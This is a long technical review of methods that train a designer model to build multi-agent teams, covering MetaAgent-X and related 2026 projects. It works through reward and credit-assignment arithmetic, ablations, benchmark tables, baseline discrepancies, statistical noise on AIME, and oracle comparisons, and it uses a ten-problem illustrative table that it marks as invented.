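The mean of the averages is 0.50 and their standard deviation is 0.177, so design A gets (0.75 − 0.50) / 0.177 = +1.41. Some software divides by three instead of four when estimating the standard deviation, which would give ±1.22 for designs A and D. Training then makes design A's script more likely and design D's less likely.

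These figures leave out the format term. If all 16 runs are well formatted, it adds 0.4 to every average and doesn't change the advantages. If only design A's runs break the format, A's average falls by 0.4 to 0.75, below the 0.90 of B and C, and its advantage becomes negative even though it has the most right answers. At this weight, formatting can outweigh a difference of one success in four.

To assign credit to the executors, the method instead puts all executor records from a problem's 16 runs into one group. Each record gets the result of the run it came from. If every team had the same number of agents, half of the records in the example would come from successful runs, so those records would have an advantage of +1 and the others −1.

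Larger teams, however, supply more records. Suppose design A is an ensemble of three solvers and a judge, and the other three designs use a single agent each. Design A then supplies 16 of the 28 records, so it provides 57% of the executors' training signal from a quarter of the runs. Its size also changes the scores of the single agents, even if they do the same work. With design A as the ensemble, 17 of the 28 records come from successful runs, so a success scores +0.80 and a failure −1.24. If design D were the ensemble instead, only 11 records would come from successful runs, and a success would score +1.24 and a failure −0.80.

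*MetaAgent-X* doesn't correct for this. A builder could do so by dividing each record's weight by the number of agents in its team.

When a team succeeds, the shared reward also credits agents that made mistakes. *MARTI* shows one way to avoid this in debates, where a program can check each agent's answer. Each agent earns its own reward, adjusted by its record in earlier rounds. In one version the adjusted reward is R + α × (R − Q), where R is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, Q is the agent's average so far, and α sets the strength of the adjustment. An agent that has been right half the time gains an extra 0.5α for a right answer and loses 0.5α for a wrong one. This doesn't work for critics or planners, because their output is not an answer to the problem.

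### Why one run per design is too few

A single run can't show whether a design is good or just lucky. Suppose one design succeeds 60% of the time and another 40%, and the method runs each the same number of times. With one run each, the worse design can succeed while the better one fails.

| Runs per design | Better design ahead | Tie | Worse design ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 48% | 16% |
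| 4 | 59% | 23% | 17% |

The better design wins about 2.3 times as often as the worse one when each is run once, and 3.4 times as often when each is run four times. Four runs also produce far fewer ties.

Four runs per design is a small sample. Even if all four designs in the earlier example had a 50% chance of success on every run, their success counts would typically vary more than 3, 2, 2 and 1 do. Design A's +1.41 could therefore be luck, and GRPO would reward it just as strongly as a real advantage. Training works only because such errors cancel out over many problems.

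### Taking turns

The designer's reward depends on how well the executors work, and the executors work inside the team the designer writes. If both change at once, neither has a stable target. *MetaAgent-X* therefore alternates between training the executors and training the designer, starting with the executors. It updates the weights using only the executors' records in an executor phase and only the designer's scripts in a designer phase. Each phase lasts 30 steps of eight problems, or 240 problems in total.

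The separation isn't complete because the two roles share weights. An update based on executor records also changes the model that writes the scripts. The phases only ensure that each update uses one kind of reward.

During training, the reward stayed fairly level in the phases that trained the designer and climbed sharply after each switch to the executors. According to the developers, more reliable executors give the designer a clearer signal, and the designer then finds structures that suit them. The curve also fits a simpler explanation, that the executors do most of the learning.

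### What each part of the training contributes

The ablations help decide between those accounts. The table compares ways of training Qwen3 8B after the cold start, and each figure is an average over three benchmarks.

| Training | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Cold start only | 37.3% | 27.0% |
| Both roles at once | 36.7% | 25.2% |
| Designer only | 38.6% | 27.5% |
| Executors only | 39.6% | 30.7% |
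| Alternating phases | 44.8% | 32.0% |

Training both roles at once improved the reward quickly, but then the model collapsed. In evaluation it often repeated meaningless tokens until it reached the length limit, and it ended up slightly worse than after the cold start.

Training only the designer added 1.3 points in mathematics and 0.5 in programming. Two of the three mathematics benchmarks are AIME exams, so one extra AIME problem moves the average by 1.1 points. Training the designer alone therefore produced almost no measurable gain. This fits the claim about the ceiling, but it isn't a clean test of frozen executors. If the roles shared weights here, as they did in the main experiments, updating the designer also changed the executors.

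Training only the executors brought rapid gains that soon levelled off. In programming, this approach came within 1.3 points of a schedule that alternated between training the designer and training the executors. In mathematics, the alternating schedule led by 5.2 points, or about five AIME problems, so training the designer seems to help there. The evidence for joint training is reasonable for mathematics but thin for programming.

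The other ablations use only the two AIME exams.

| Setting | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main setting (four designs, four runs each, shared weights) | 40.0% | 33.3% |
| Eight designs, one run each | 33.3% | 30.0% |
| Separate weights for designer and executors | 33.3% | 26.7% |

Four designs with four runs each beat eight designs with one run each by only two problems on one exam and one problem on the other. The comparison also favours the four designs, because they use 16 runs per problem and the eight designs use only eight. A fair comparison would use 16 designs with one run each, which would show whether it is better to run a few designs several times or to try more designs once. The arithmetic above is a better reason for repeated runs than this result.

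The designer and executors solved two more problems on each exam when they shared weights than when they had separate weights. *MetaAgent-X* attributes this to what the model learns in one role also helping it in the other. Another possible reason is that, with alternating training phases, each separate model would receive only half of the updates.

Phase length also matters. When the active role changed at every step, training collapsed after about 150 steps. Phases of 10 and 30 steps were much more stable, and 30 gave the highest final reward. The developers didn't test longer phases, so the best length may be more than 30 steps.

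Changing both sides together can work in other setups. *HarnessX* updates the harness and the model in the same iteration, using a shared store of past runs. It changes the harness through edits rather than updates to the model's weights, which probably avoids the interference seen in *MetaAgent-X*.

### Giving credit to individual decisions

Several projects from 2026 try to find out which part of a design was responsible for the result. For each problem, Wu and Lu sample several ways to split it into subtasks, then sample several sets of team structures for each split. They score each set only against others for the same split, and each split by the average result of its sets. This is the same two-level tree as in *MetaAgent-X*, except that the second level contains different sets of team structures instead of repeated runs.

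They also don't divide by the standard deviation. On the example with 3, 2, 2 and 1 successes, their formula for a split gives +0.25, 0, 0 and −0.25, so a small difference leads to a small update.

Separate credit raised Wu and Lu's average score over eight benchmarks from 49.6% to 51.9%, the largest gain from any part of the planner they tested. They trained every version with the same budget of runs, so this is better evidence for two-level credit than the comparison in *MetaAgent-X*. Adding the penalty for extra calls then cut executor calls per problem from 7.78 to 5.35 and lowered the score by only 0.4 points.

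In *E3-ORCH*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a designer that works in stages. At each stage it sets an intermediate goal, writes a plan for it and reads the results before going on. The executors are frozen. During training, the method picks one decision in a finished run, keeps everything before it, and has the designer make that decision again and continue to the end. Both runs share the same history up to that decision, so any difference between them comes from the decision or from later luck.

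The number of runs behind each decision varies, and Liu and colleagues' reward takes that into account. It estimates the probability that a decision with k successes in n runs is better than one with no successes in n runs:

R = 1 − B(k + 1, 2n − k + 2) / B(k + 1, n − k + 1),

where B is the beta function, a standard function in probability theory. No successes give 0.5 for any n. In the example, 3, 2 and 1 successes in four runs give 0.98, 0.92 and 0.78. One success in a single run gives only 0.83, less than two in four, because one run is weak evidence. The reward thus measures how sure the method can be that a decision is better than useless, not how good it is, and it hardly separates good decisions from very good ones.

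The method also scores cost and valid formatting, and normalises each reward separately before adding them. The ablations use Qwen2.5 7B executors on benchmarks for mathematics, simulated household and shopping tasks, and research questions.

- Independent runs instead of the tree lowered scores by 3.5 to 4.2 points and used 13% to 33% more tokens.
- A plain average of successes instead of the formula lowered scores by 1.7 to 3.3 points.
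- Adding the rewards before normalising lowered scores by 1.3 to 2.0 points.
- Without the cost reward, scores fell by 0.7 to 1.7 points and token use rose by 24% to 82%.

The third result is relevant to *MetaAgent-X*, which adds its format term to the right-or-wrong reward before normalising. Normalising the two separately would let a builder control how much formatting counts, but nobody has tested this change in *MetaAgent-X*.

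*COLLATOR* (2026) assigns credit to individual fields of a team's specification. After initial supervised training, and alongside ordinary GRPO, it changes one field, runs both versions of the team and compares their rewards. If a team with three solvers gets a higher reward than the same team with two, only the tokens that set the number of solvers get the credit. This method is precise, but each comparison needs another run of the team, and luck can affect a single run of each version just as it can affect a single run per design.

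*MAS-Gate* (2026) measures the impact of each agent in a run and adds the average to the right-or-wrong reward. Two failed teams can then earn different rewards if one team's agents were more useful on average.

### Rewards without running the team

Running the teams uses most of the training compute. In the running example, a run with one round of reflection uses 28,500 units and a designer call uses 8,500. Sixteen reflection runs and four designs use 490,000 units, as much as 47 single-agent runs, and the executors account for 93% of that. A 30-step phase covering 240 problems in total would use as much as about 11,200 single-agent runs.

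Tsang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Multi-Agent Orchestration*, train a separate model to score a design without running its executors, and report up to ten times fewer training tokens. *Orchestra-o1* (2026) uses an existing model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as a judge for the same purpose. The judge receives the question, the correct answer, the work so far and an expert's decision at the same point. It rates whether the designer's decision is well formed, valid, suited to the available tools and strategically useful.

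These scores are less noisy than a single run but can be wrong in a consistent direction. If the judge prefers elaborate teams, the designer will learn to write elaborate teams, and there will be no failed runs to correct it. Comparing the designer's choice with an expert's also makes it hard for the designer to discover that one agent would have been enough. A builder who trains on these scores should still run a sample of the teams during training and check that high-scoring designs solve more problems.

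*CB-Orchestrator* saves tokens by training a much simpler chooser, a contextual bandit, which picks one workflow at a time from a fixed pool and learns only from that workflow's result. On the MATH benchmark it reached 54.4% after 800 rounds, levelling off after about 650. It used at least 40% fewer training tokens than the rival methods that report their training token use, or at least 29% fewer if the tokens used to build the pool are counted. The saving is largest when a builder can reuse the pool, but the bandit can't write a new team for a problem that none of the stored workflows suits.

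## What trained designers choose and what they gain

After training, the *MetaAgent-X* designer gave most competition problems to a solver with a critic and rarely used an ensemble. The table shows how often it chose each structure on the paper's six benchmarks. The AIME rows cover three runs of each exam, so 18.9% means 17 of 90 choices.

| Benchmark | Ensemble | Reflection | Single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
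| AIME 2024 | 11.1% | 70.0% | 18.9% |
| AIME 2025 | 11.1% | 73.3% | 15.6% |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 8.8% | 44.8% | 46.4% |
| CodeContests (programming) | 10.9% | 62.4% | 26.7% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 3.8% | 52.6% | 43.5% |
| APPS (programming) | 1.0% | 43.8% | 55.2% |

The designer uses one agent more often on easier benchmarks. Untrained Qwen3 8B, answering alone, solves 16% to 21% of the problems in CodeContests and the two AIME exams, and the designer uses one agent for 16% to 27% of those problems. On the other three benchmarks, untrained Qwen3 8B alone solves 23% to 55% of the problems, and the designer uses one agent for 44% to 55%.

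This suggests that the designer responds to difficulty, but it could have learned only to recognise the style of an AIME problem. The evidence would be better if, within a single benchmark, the problems the designer gave to one agent were the ones that one agent usually solves. *MetaAgent-X* doesn't report whether this is so.

### The move away from ensembles

The designer used ensembles far more often after the cold start, when it had only imitated DeepSeek-V3.2, than after reinforcement learning. The table shows the shares at both stages.

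| Structure | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 44.4% → 11.1% | 51.1% → 11.1% | 36.6% → 8.8% |
| Reflection | 38.9% → 70.0% | 41.1% → 73.3% | 21.1% → 44.8% |
| Single agent | 16.7% → 18.9% | 7.8% → 15.6% | 42.3% → 46.4% |

Nearly all of the share that ensembles lost went to reflection. *MetaAgent-X* interprets this as a preference for repeated checking on hard problems, but the weakness of small ensembles may explain as much of the shift. The solvers and the judge share one set of weights, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Reflection also gives a second turn to a solver that contradicts itself or runs out of tokens, which an ensemble does not. The cold-start examples came from a much stronger model, which may have been better at judging its own solvers.

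Training can also cause one structure to displace the rest even when it is only slightly better on average, because GRPO rewards a narrow lead as strongly as a wide one.

The shift also reduced the teams' compute, although the reward doesn't penalise compute use. If reflection takes 2.7 runs and an ensemble takes 3.9, as in the running example, the average AIME 2024 problem took 2.9 runs before reinforcement learning and 2.5 after it. The designer's own call adds about 0.8, so the trained system uses about 3.3 runs per problem, between a three-sample and a four-sample vote.

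### Accuracy with the 8B and 4B models

*MetaAgent-X* compares its system with an untrained single agent, a single agent trained by GRPO on the same mix of math and programming problems, and several automatic designers. One of these designers, ScoreFlow, trains a model to write workflows by showing it pairs of better and worse ones. The first table gives the results for Qwen3 8B as percentages.

| Method | LiveCodeBench | APPS | CodeContests | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | OlympiadBench | Average |
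|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 22.8 | 30.2 | 15.8 | 18.3 | 20.9 | 55.0 | 27.2 |
| Trained single agent | 25.7 | 37.0 | 12.1 | 18.3 | 26.7 | 54.8 | 29.1 |
| AFlow | 28.6 | 27.4 | 15.8 | 16.7 | 20.8 | 35.3 | 24.1 |
| ADAS | 20.0 | 27.0 | 12.2 | 13.3 | 16.7 | 32.9 | 20.4 |
| ScoreFlow | 25.9 | 26.5 | 13.3 | 28.9 | 20.0 | 51.3 | 27.7 |
| MaAS | 24.3 | 30.0 | 15.2 | 45.8 | 29.2 | 48.9 | 32.2 |
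| Designer and executors, cold start | 36.0 | 32.0 | 13.0 | 33.0 | 20.0 | 59.0 | 32.2 |
| Designer and executors, final | 41.0 | 38.0 | 17.0 | 40.0 | 33.3 | 61.0 | 38.3 |

The second table gives the same comparison for Qwen3 4B.

| Method | LiveCodeBench | APPS | CodeContests | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | OlympiadBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 13.8 | 27.4 | 14.8 | 20.0 | 19.1 | 33.2 | 21.4 |
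| Trained single agent | 16.7 | 35.6 | 18.6 | 29.1 | 26.7 | 47.1 | 29.0 |
| AFlow | 28.0 | 23.2 | 13.3 | 16.7 | 13.3 | 40.6 | 22.5 |
| ADAS | 16.0 | 28.0 | 12.2 | 10.0 | 23.0 | 32.8 | 20.3 |
| ScoreFlow | 23.4 | 24.5 | 11.9 | 26.4 | 16.7 | 57.0 | 26.7 |
| MaAS | 24.3 | 23.8 | 9.1 | 16.7 | 25.0 | 45.2 | 24.0 |
| Designer and executors, cold start | 32.0 | 32.0 | 6.0 | 30.0 | 16.7 | 57.0 | 29.0 |
| Designer and executors, final | 36.0 | 36.7 | 14.2 | 33.3 | 26.7 | 58.2 | 34.2 |

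The final system has the best average for both models. It beats the untrained single agent by 11.2 points with the 8B model and by 12.8 with the 4B model. Training the single agent too reduces the lead to 9.2 points with the 8B model and 5.2 with the 4B model, and this smaller lead varies a great deal between benchmarks.

| Lead over the trained single agent, in points | LiveCodeBench | APPS | CodeContests | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | OlympiadBench |
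|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | +15.3 | +1.0 | +4.9 | +21.7 | +6.7 | +6.2 |
| 4B | +19.3 | +1.1 | −4.4 | +4.2 | 0.0 | +11.1 |

With the 4B model, the trained single agent ties the final system on AIME 2025 and beats it on CodeContests, where the untrained single agent also scores slightly higher. LiveCodeBench accounts for more than 60% of the 4B system's total lead, and the average lead on the other five benchmarks is only 2.4 points.

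*MetaAgent-X* reports in its abstract that its system consistently outperforms other automatic methods, with gains of up to 21.7%. That figure is the system's lead, in percentage points, over the untrained single agent on AIME 2024 with the 8B model. With the 4B model, the lead over the untrained single agent was larger on LiveCodeBench (22.2 points) and OlympiadBench (25.0 points). Another automatic method, MaAS, beat the 8B system on AIME 2024, with 45.8% against 40.0%. AFM-Coder, a 7-billion-parameter model trained for programming, beat the final 8B system on CodeContests, with 21.2% against 17.0%, but scored only 8% to 22% on the mathematics benchmarks.

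The MaAS result is also uncertain because the test set was small. *MetaAgent-X* used a fifth of each benchmark to train MaAS and the rest to test it, which leaves 24 of the 30 AIME problems. The score of 45.8% corresponds to 11 of 24. Depending on the six missing problems, MaAS could have scored from 37% to 57% on the whole exam. With the 4B model, it solved only 4 of 24.

### What the trained single agent went without

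The trained single agent is the fairest baseline in these tables, but it lacked some of the team's advantages, including a cold start. The designer and executors imitated 11,000 examples from DeepSeek-V3.2 before reinforcement learning, while *MetaAgent-X* describes only reinforcement learning for the single agent. The cold start alone raised the team's average by 5.0 points with the 8B model and 7.6 with the 4B model, which gave the 4B system the same average as the trained single agent. Reinforcement learning then added 6.2 points for the 8B model and 5.2 for the 4B model. A single agent that had also imitated DeepSeek's solutions might have closed part of the gap.

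The team probably also had tools that the single agent lacked. The solver and tester in the array-eversion run could execute Python, whereas *MetaAgent-X* describes the untrained single agent only as direct prompting. This may explain why the lead on LiveCodeBench is so large. On that benchmark, the 8B system was already 13 points ahead of the untrained single agent after the cold start, and AFlow, whose programming workflows include a testing step, doubled the 4B single agent's score. Testing a single agent that can run its programs would show how much of the lead comes from the tool.

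*MetaAgent-X* also doesn't compare its finished system with a vote that uses the same amount of compute. On AIME, the system uses about as much compute as three or four single runs, so the natural comparison is a vote over three or four answers from the final model. The paper doesn't report the final model's accuracy when it answers alone, even for a single answer. Ke and colleagues, using a much stronger model, found that a five-sample vote beat one chain of thought by 6.7 points on AIME 2025. The 8B system beat the trained single agent by the same margin on that benchmark.

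### Single-agent scores from another source

The AIME 2025 baselines in *MetaAgent-X* probably come from the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), written by the model's developers. That report averages 64 attempts per problem and gives exactly the same scores for the untrained agents, 20.9% for the 8B model and 19.1% for the 4B model. *MetaAgent-X* ran each AIME exam three times and averaged the results. Three runs of 30 problems make 90 attempts, so neither score is possible under this procedure. For example, a score can be 20.0% or 21.1% but nothing in between.

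The same report gives higher AIME 2024 scores for the models alone than *MetaAgent-X* does, with 29.1% instead of 18.3% for the 8B model and 25.0% instead of 20.0% for the 4B model. With the developers' figures, the 8B system's headline gain on that exam falls from 21.7 points to 10.9, and the 4B system's gain falls from 13.3 to 8.3. The 8B system's average gain over the untrained agent across all six benchmarks falls from 11.2 points to 9.4.

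Some of the difference may be real, since Qwen allowed answers of up to 38,912 tokens on AIME and *MetaAgent-X* allowed 8,192, which would cut off some long solutions. But if the AIME 2025 baselines do come from Qwen, the paper measured its baselines on one exam under the short limit and took those for the other from tests under the long limit.

Two more scores need checking. The trained 4B agent's 29.1% on AIME 2024 is another score that three runs can't produce, and it equals Qwen's figure for the untrained 8B model, so it may be in the wrong row. The untrained 8B agent's 22.8% on LiveCodeBench also matches Qwen's figure, but Qwen's is for version 5 of the benchmark and *MetaAgent-X* tests version 6. Any one match could be a coincidence, but the 18.2-point gain over the untrained agent on LiveCodeBench may compare two different sets of problems. The comparison with the trained single agent,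 which scored 25.7%, is safer.

### How much 30 problems can show

The 8B system's lead over the trained single agent on AIME 2025 is two problems out of 30, and the 4B system's lead on AIME 2024 is little more than one. Repeated runs of one model can differ by more than that. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that small reasoning models' scores typically varied across random seeds by 3.3 to 7.7 points on AIME 2024, compared with 0.2 to 1.9 points on MATH-500. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) found that even averages of five runs can differ by 5 to 10 points on AIME 2025.

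If a model's score varies by about 5.5 points from run to run, the difference between two averages of three runs has a margin of error of about nine points either way. Of the four AIME leads over the trained single agent, only the 8B lead on AIME 2024 is larger than that, and its baseline of 18.3% is the one that does not match Qwen's.

The other benchmarks are larger, and their structure shares fit test sets of 165 problems for CodeContests, 500 for APPS, 674 for OlympiadBench and 1,055 for LiveCodeBench. With three runs of each AIME exam, these sizes add up to the 2,574 workflows that *MetaAgent-X* reports. A 15-point lead on 1,055 problems is too large to be chance. The gains on OlympiadBench are also probably real, but the 8B model's eight-problem lead on CodeContests could be luck. The strongest evidence for the system therefore comes from LiveCodeBench, where tools are most likely to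 have helped.

*One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of methods that train a model on its own outputs, adds two warnings about AIME gains in small models. Some models' training data includes problems from AIME 2024, so some models can complete half of the problem statements from memory. On Qwen models, even a random training signal can raise the score. The review recommends testing on newer problems, replicating the results outside the Qwen family, using equal compute and comparing against a meaningless training signal.

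*MetaAgent-X* used only Qwen models and had no meaningless-signal control, but there is no sign that memorised problems inflated its result. With Qwen's own baselines, the gain is 10.9 points on AIME 2024 and 12.4 on the newer AIME 2025. The paper's baselines give a larger gain on AIME 2024, 21.7 points, and the same gain on AIME 2025.

### Did better design bring half of the gain?

*MetaAgent-X* attributes half of the improvement from reinforcement learning to the designer and half to the executors, based on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. Among the problems that the final system solved and the cold-start system missed, half kept the same structure, which the paper counts as better execution. For the other half, the designer switched to a simpler structure, which the paper counts as better design.

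This claim is based on very few problems. The cold-start system solved six exam problems (20.0%) and the final system solved ten (33.3%). If the final system still solved all of the earlier six, it gained four, two on each side of the split. It gained at most ten, or five on each side. Just one problem on the other side of the split would change the proportions noticeably.

A bigger sample wouldn't fix the method, because the designer switched structures on many problems anyway. On AIME 2025 the share of ensembles fell from 51.1% to 11.1%, so the designer changed the structure on at least 40% of problems. If its old and new choices were unrelated, it would have changed 63%. So even if structure made no difference to accuracy and the whole improvement came from better executors, between 40% and 63% of the newly solved problems would have a new structure. The reported 50% is within that range,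 so it is no evidence that the switches helped.

The other half is ambiguous too, because the designer can keep the same structure for a problem but write the solver a better hint, and the paper would count the result as better execution.

The paper's example for design is the circle-packing problem, where the structure, the hints and the model weights all changed together. Its example for execution is a programming problem about divisors, which the cold-start and trained versions both gave to a solver and a tester. The cold-start executors kept counting some divisors twice, while the trained ones used tests to find and fix the mistake.

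The ablations are better evidence, and they suggest that the gains come more from training the executors than from training the designer. Training only the designer added about one point in mathematics, although alternating between the two roles beat training the executors alone by about five points. A builder with the cold-start and final weights could settle the question by running the final designer's scripts with the cold-start executors, and the cold-start designer's scripts with the final executors, on a large benchmark such as LiveCodeBench. If the final scripts raised the score whichever executors ran them, the gain could be attributed to the designer.

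### What a designer learns with stronger executors

Ke and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter designer to direct a far stronger executor, GPT-OSS-120B, at its low reasoning setting. They tested it on AIME, GPQA and two benchmarks that require searching, BrowseComp-Plus and HotpotQA, whose answers combine facts from several articles. The table compares the designer with a single chain of thought and with its best ready-made agent used on every problem. Scores are averages over eight runs.

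| Benchmark | Test questions | Chain of thought | Best ready-made agent | Trained designer | Lead over the best agent, in questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 50.0% | 62.1% (debate) | 66.3% | 1.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 45.0% | 57.5% (debate) | 61.3% | 1.1 |
| GPQA | 198 | 60.5% | 64.1% (debate) | 65.2% | 2.1 |
| HotpotQA | 200 | 33.6% | 46.4% (search) | 49.0% | 5.1 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 200 | 1.1% | 8.6% (search) | 11.0% | 4.9 |

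The designer leads on all five benchmarks, but by no more than about five questions on any of them. Using the best agent every time would have given most of the same advantage over a chain of thought. On GPQA, AFlow scored 65.4%, slightly higher than the designer, but the designer's result is still respectable because it had trained only on mathematics problems.

On AIME 2024, where Ke and colleagues allowed only one sub-agent, the designer gave most problems to the solver with a critic or the debate, the two agents that did best on that exam when used alone. The designer in *MetaAgent-X* made much the same choice with far weaker executors, giving 70% of the same problems to a solver and a critic.

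The designer picks mostly between two agents but scores higher than either, perhaps because it has learned which problems suit which agent. It also chooses the debaters' roles and can reword the problem before passing it on, and either may help. The lead is small enough to be partly luck, though the designer scores higher on both exams. Reporting the designer's score with its choices shuffled among problems would separate the effect of matching agents to problems from the other explanations.

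On the two search benchmarks, the designer could use any number of agents. On BrowseComp-Plus, it usually started three or four searches in parallel and had another agent combine the findings. On HotpotQA, it mostly used one search agent followed by one agent that wrote the answer, although some questions would allow parallel searches. Ke and colleagues suggest that HotpotQA's questions are simple enough for one search.

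Ke and colleagues say on their project page that these choices are a sign that the designer adapts to each task, which is reasonable for the two search benchmarks. But each designer was trained on the kind of question it was later tested on, so it could learn one default choice per benchmark, which is a weaker form of adaptation than deciding problem by problem.

The gain on BrowseComp-Plus also came with more compute, since three or four searches involve reading several times as much as one. Ke and colleagues didn't give the single search agent the same budget, which matters on this kind of task because Anthropic found that token use alone explained most of the variation in performance on BrowseComp.

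Training taught the designer something that stronger models didn't infer from the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.5, as an untrained designer with the same executors, scored 45.6% on AIME 2024 and 21.7% on GPQA, well below a single chain of thought. GPT-5 scored 25.9% on HotpotQA, where a chain of thought without search reached 33.6%. But what the designer learned may be fairly basic, because a builder could find the best of five ready-made agents for a benchmark by running each on a few hundred questions.

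### The same models with more reasoning

Both projects ran their executors with little or no private reasoning. *MetaAgent-X* switched off Qwen3's thinking mode, and Ke and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B at its lowest reasoning setting. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) give the developers' own scores for single agents with more reasoning.

| Executor and benchmark | Single agent in the designer's paper | Trained designer's system | Same model alone with more reasoning |
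|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, AIME 2024 | 18.3% | 40.0% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3 8B, AIME 2025 | 20.9% | 33.3% | 67.3% |
| Qwen3 4B, AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 33.3% | 73.8% |
| Qwen3 4B, AIME 2025 | 19.1% | 26.7% | 65.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2024 | 50.0% | 66.3% | 80.4% (medium), 95.8% (high) |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 45.0% | 61.3% | 80.0% (medium), 92.5% (high) |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA | 60.5% | 65.2% | 73.1% (medium), 80.1% (high) |

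In every row, the single agent with more reasoning beats the trained designer's system by more than seven points. Qwen3 4B alone in thinking mode scores nearly twice as high on AIME 2024 as the trained 8B team. On GPQA, OpenAI reports 67.1% for GPT-OSS-120B at the low setting, already above the trained designer's 65.2%. Ke and colleagues' chain-of-thought baseline scored 60.5% at the same setting, so their prompt or limits probably lowered the single agent's score.

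More reasoning uses more tokens, and the two sources don't give matching token counts, so the table isn't a matched comparison. The token limits are similar for Qwen3, though. Qwen let the thinking model write up to 38,912 tokens per AIME answer. In *MetaAgent-X*, a designer, a solver, a critic and a revision step may each use up to 8,192 tokens, or 32,768 in total. For a builder who can switch on thinking, doing so is the first thing to try.

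These scores make it risky to copy the designers' choices for executors that think before answering. The preference for a critic comes from models that had little room to check their own work. When Li and colleagues let a small model think first, adding a critic lowered its score on HumanEval. A designer trained for thinking executors might still help, but neither project trained one.

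## Testing whether the designer's choices help

A trained designer can beat a single agent without choosing well. If it has learned to put a critic on nearly every problem, a builder could get most of the same gain by always using a critic, with no designer to train or run. To check this, a builder has to run every structure on every test problem, including the structures the designer didn't pick, and compare the designer's score with three others:

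- Best fixed structure: the one that scores highest when used on every problem.
- Random choice in the same proportions: the designer's own picks, shuffled among the problems.
- Oracle: a chooser that knows which structures succeeded on each problem and always picks one of them.

The best fixed choice and the oracle come from algorithm selection, a field that builds programs to pick a solver for each instance of a hard computing problem. *ASlib* (2015), a benchmark library for that field, calls them the single best solver and the virtual best solver.

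### Ten invented problems

The results in this table are invented. A tick marks a right answer, and each structure ran once on each problem.

| Problem | Single agent | Ensemble | Reflection | Designer's pick | Designer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | Single agent | ✓ |
| 2 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | Single agent | ✓ |
| 3 | ✓ | ✓ | – | Single agent | ✓ |
| 4 | ✓ | – | ✓ | Reflection | ✓ |
| 5 | – | ✓ | ✓ | Reflection | ✓ |
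| 6 | – | – | ✓ | Reflection | ✓ |
| 7 | – | – | ✓ | Reflection | ✓ |
| 8 | – | ✓ | – | Reflection | – |
| 9 | – | – | – | Ensemble | – |
| 10 | – | – | – | Reflection | – |
| Right answers | 4 | 5 | 6 | | 7 |

The designer picked the single agent three times, the ensemble once and reflection six times. Shuffling those picks among the problems would give 0.3 × 4 + 0.1 × 5 + 0.6 × 6 = 5.3 right answers on average. The designer got 7 right, 1.7 more than that, which suggests that it matches structures to problems. But the shuffled picks average 0.7 fewer right answers than using reflection for every problem, because four of them go to weaker structures. The designer therefore beats reflection, the best fixed structure, by only 1.7 − 0.7 = 1 problem.

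That lead comes entirely from problem 3, and the designer needs more compute to get it. It uses 3.1 runs per problem in the running example, including its own call, while constant reflection uses 2.7.

On problems 1, 2, 9 and 10 all three structures give the same result, so the choice affects only the cost. *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (2026) gives a rule for the rest. A chooser beats the best fixed structure only if it picks a successful one on more than 1 − L/D of the problems where the structures disagree. D is the share of problems with such disagreement, and L is the oracle's lead over the best fixed structure. Here the structures disagree on six problems and the oracle leads by two, so the threshold is 1 − 2/6, or 67%. The designer picked a successful structure on five of the six, or 83%.

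Each structure's accuracy on the problems the designer gave it can't replace these forced runs. The single agent solved all three of its problems and reflection solved four of its six, but the problems differed in difficulty. In *PRISM*, Dat, Li and Wang (2026) report a similar comparison for a designer that gave the same three roles to about 35% of problems. On four mathematics benchmarks, accuracy with that default team ranged from 3.4 points lower to 2.0 points higher than with other teams. This doesn't show whether another team would have done better on the same questions, so they also ran chosen teams on one fixed set of questions and varied only the roles.

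### How much of the oracle's lead is luck

Ten problems can't show that this designer chooses well, or that a better one is possible. The oracle gets 8 of the ten invented problems right, but luck alone could produce that score. Suppose that on every problem the single agent has a 40% chance of success, the ensemble 50% and reflection 60%, each independent of the others. At least one succeeds on 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 88% of problems, so the oracle averages 8.8 out of ten. No designer could average more than 6, because it has to commit to one structure before it sees any answers. A designer that made its ten picks at random would still score 7 or more 22% of the time.

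*Bias in Algorithm Portfolio Performance Evaluation* (Cameron, Hoos and Leyton-Brown, 2016) describes this bias for algorithm selection, where running every solver once and reporting the best result per instance makes the oracle look better than it is. *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?* (Chen, 2026) measured the excess for language models, using 11 open models with 30 answers each per question. The chance that at least one model is right exceeded the best model's chance on each question by 0.4 points on GSM8K, 3.5 on MATH-500 and 5.1 on GPQA. A chooser that commits to one model cannot gain these extra points.

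The usual remedy is to run each structure several times, use half of the runs to pick the best structure for each problem, and score that structure on the other half. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) applied a similar check to an oracle that chooses how many samples vote on each problem. The oracle scored 14 points above a single sample with a Qwen model and 17 with a Llama model, but 4 to 5 of those points probably came from choosing and scoring on the same samples.

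Luck doesn't explain every gap. In *The Routing Plateau* (2026), an oracle over nine models stayed close to its original score when each model's result on a question was a majority vote over ten answers. Trained routers, which pick a model for each question, still levelled off well below it. Even when a difference between structures is real, it may be impossible to predict from the problem text. In one test in *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, the models in a pool really did differ in what they could solve, but the routers recovered none of the possible gain. In another, a visible feature of the question determined the best model, and a router recovered a little over half of the possible gain.

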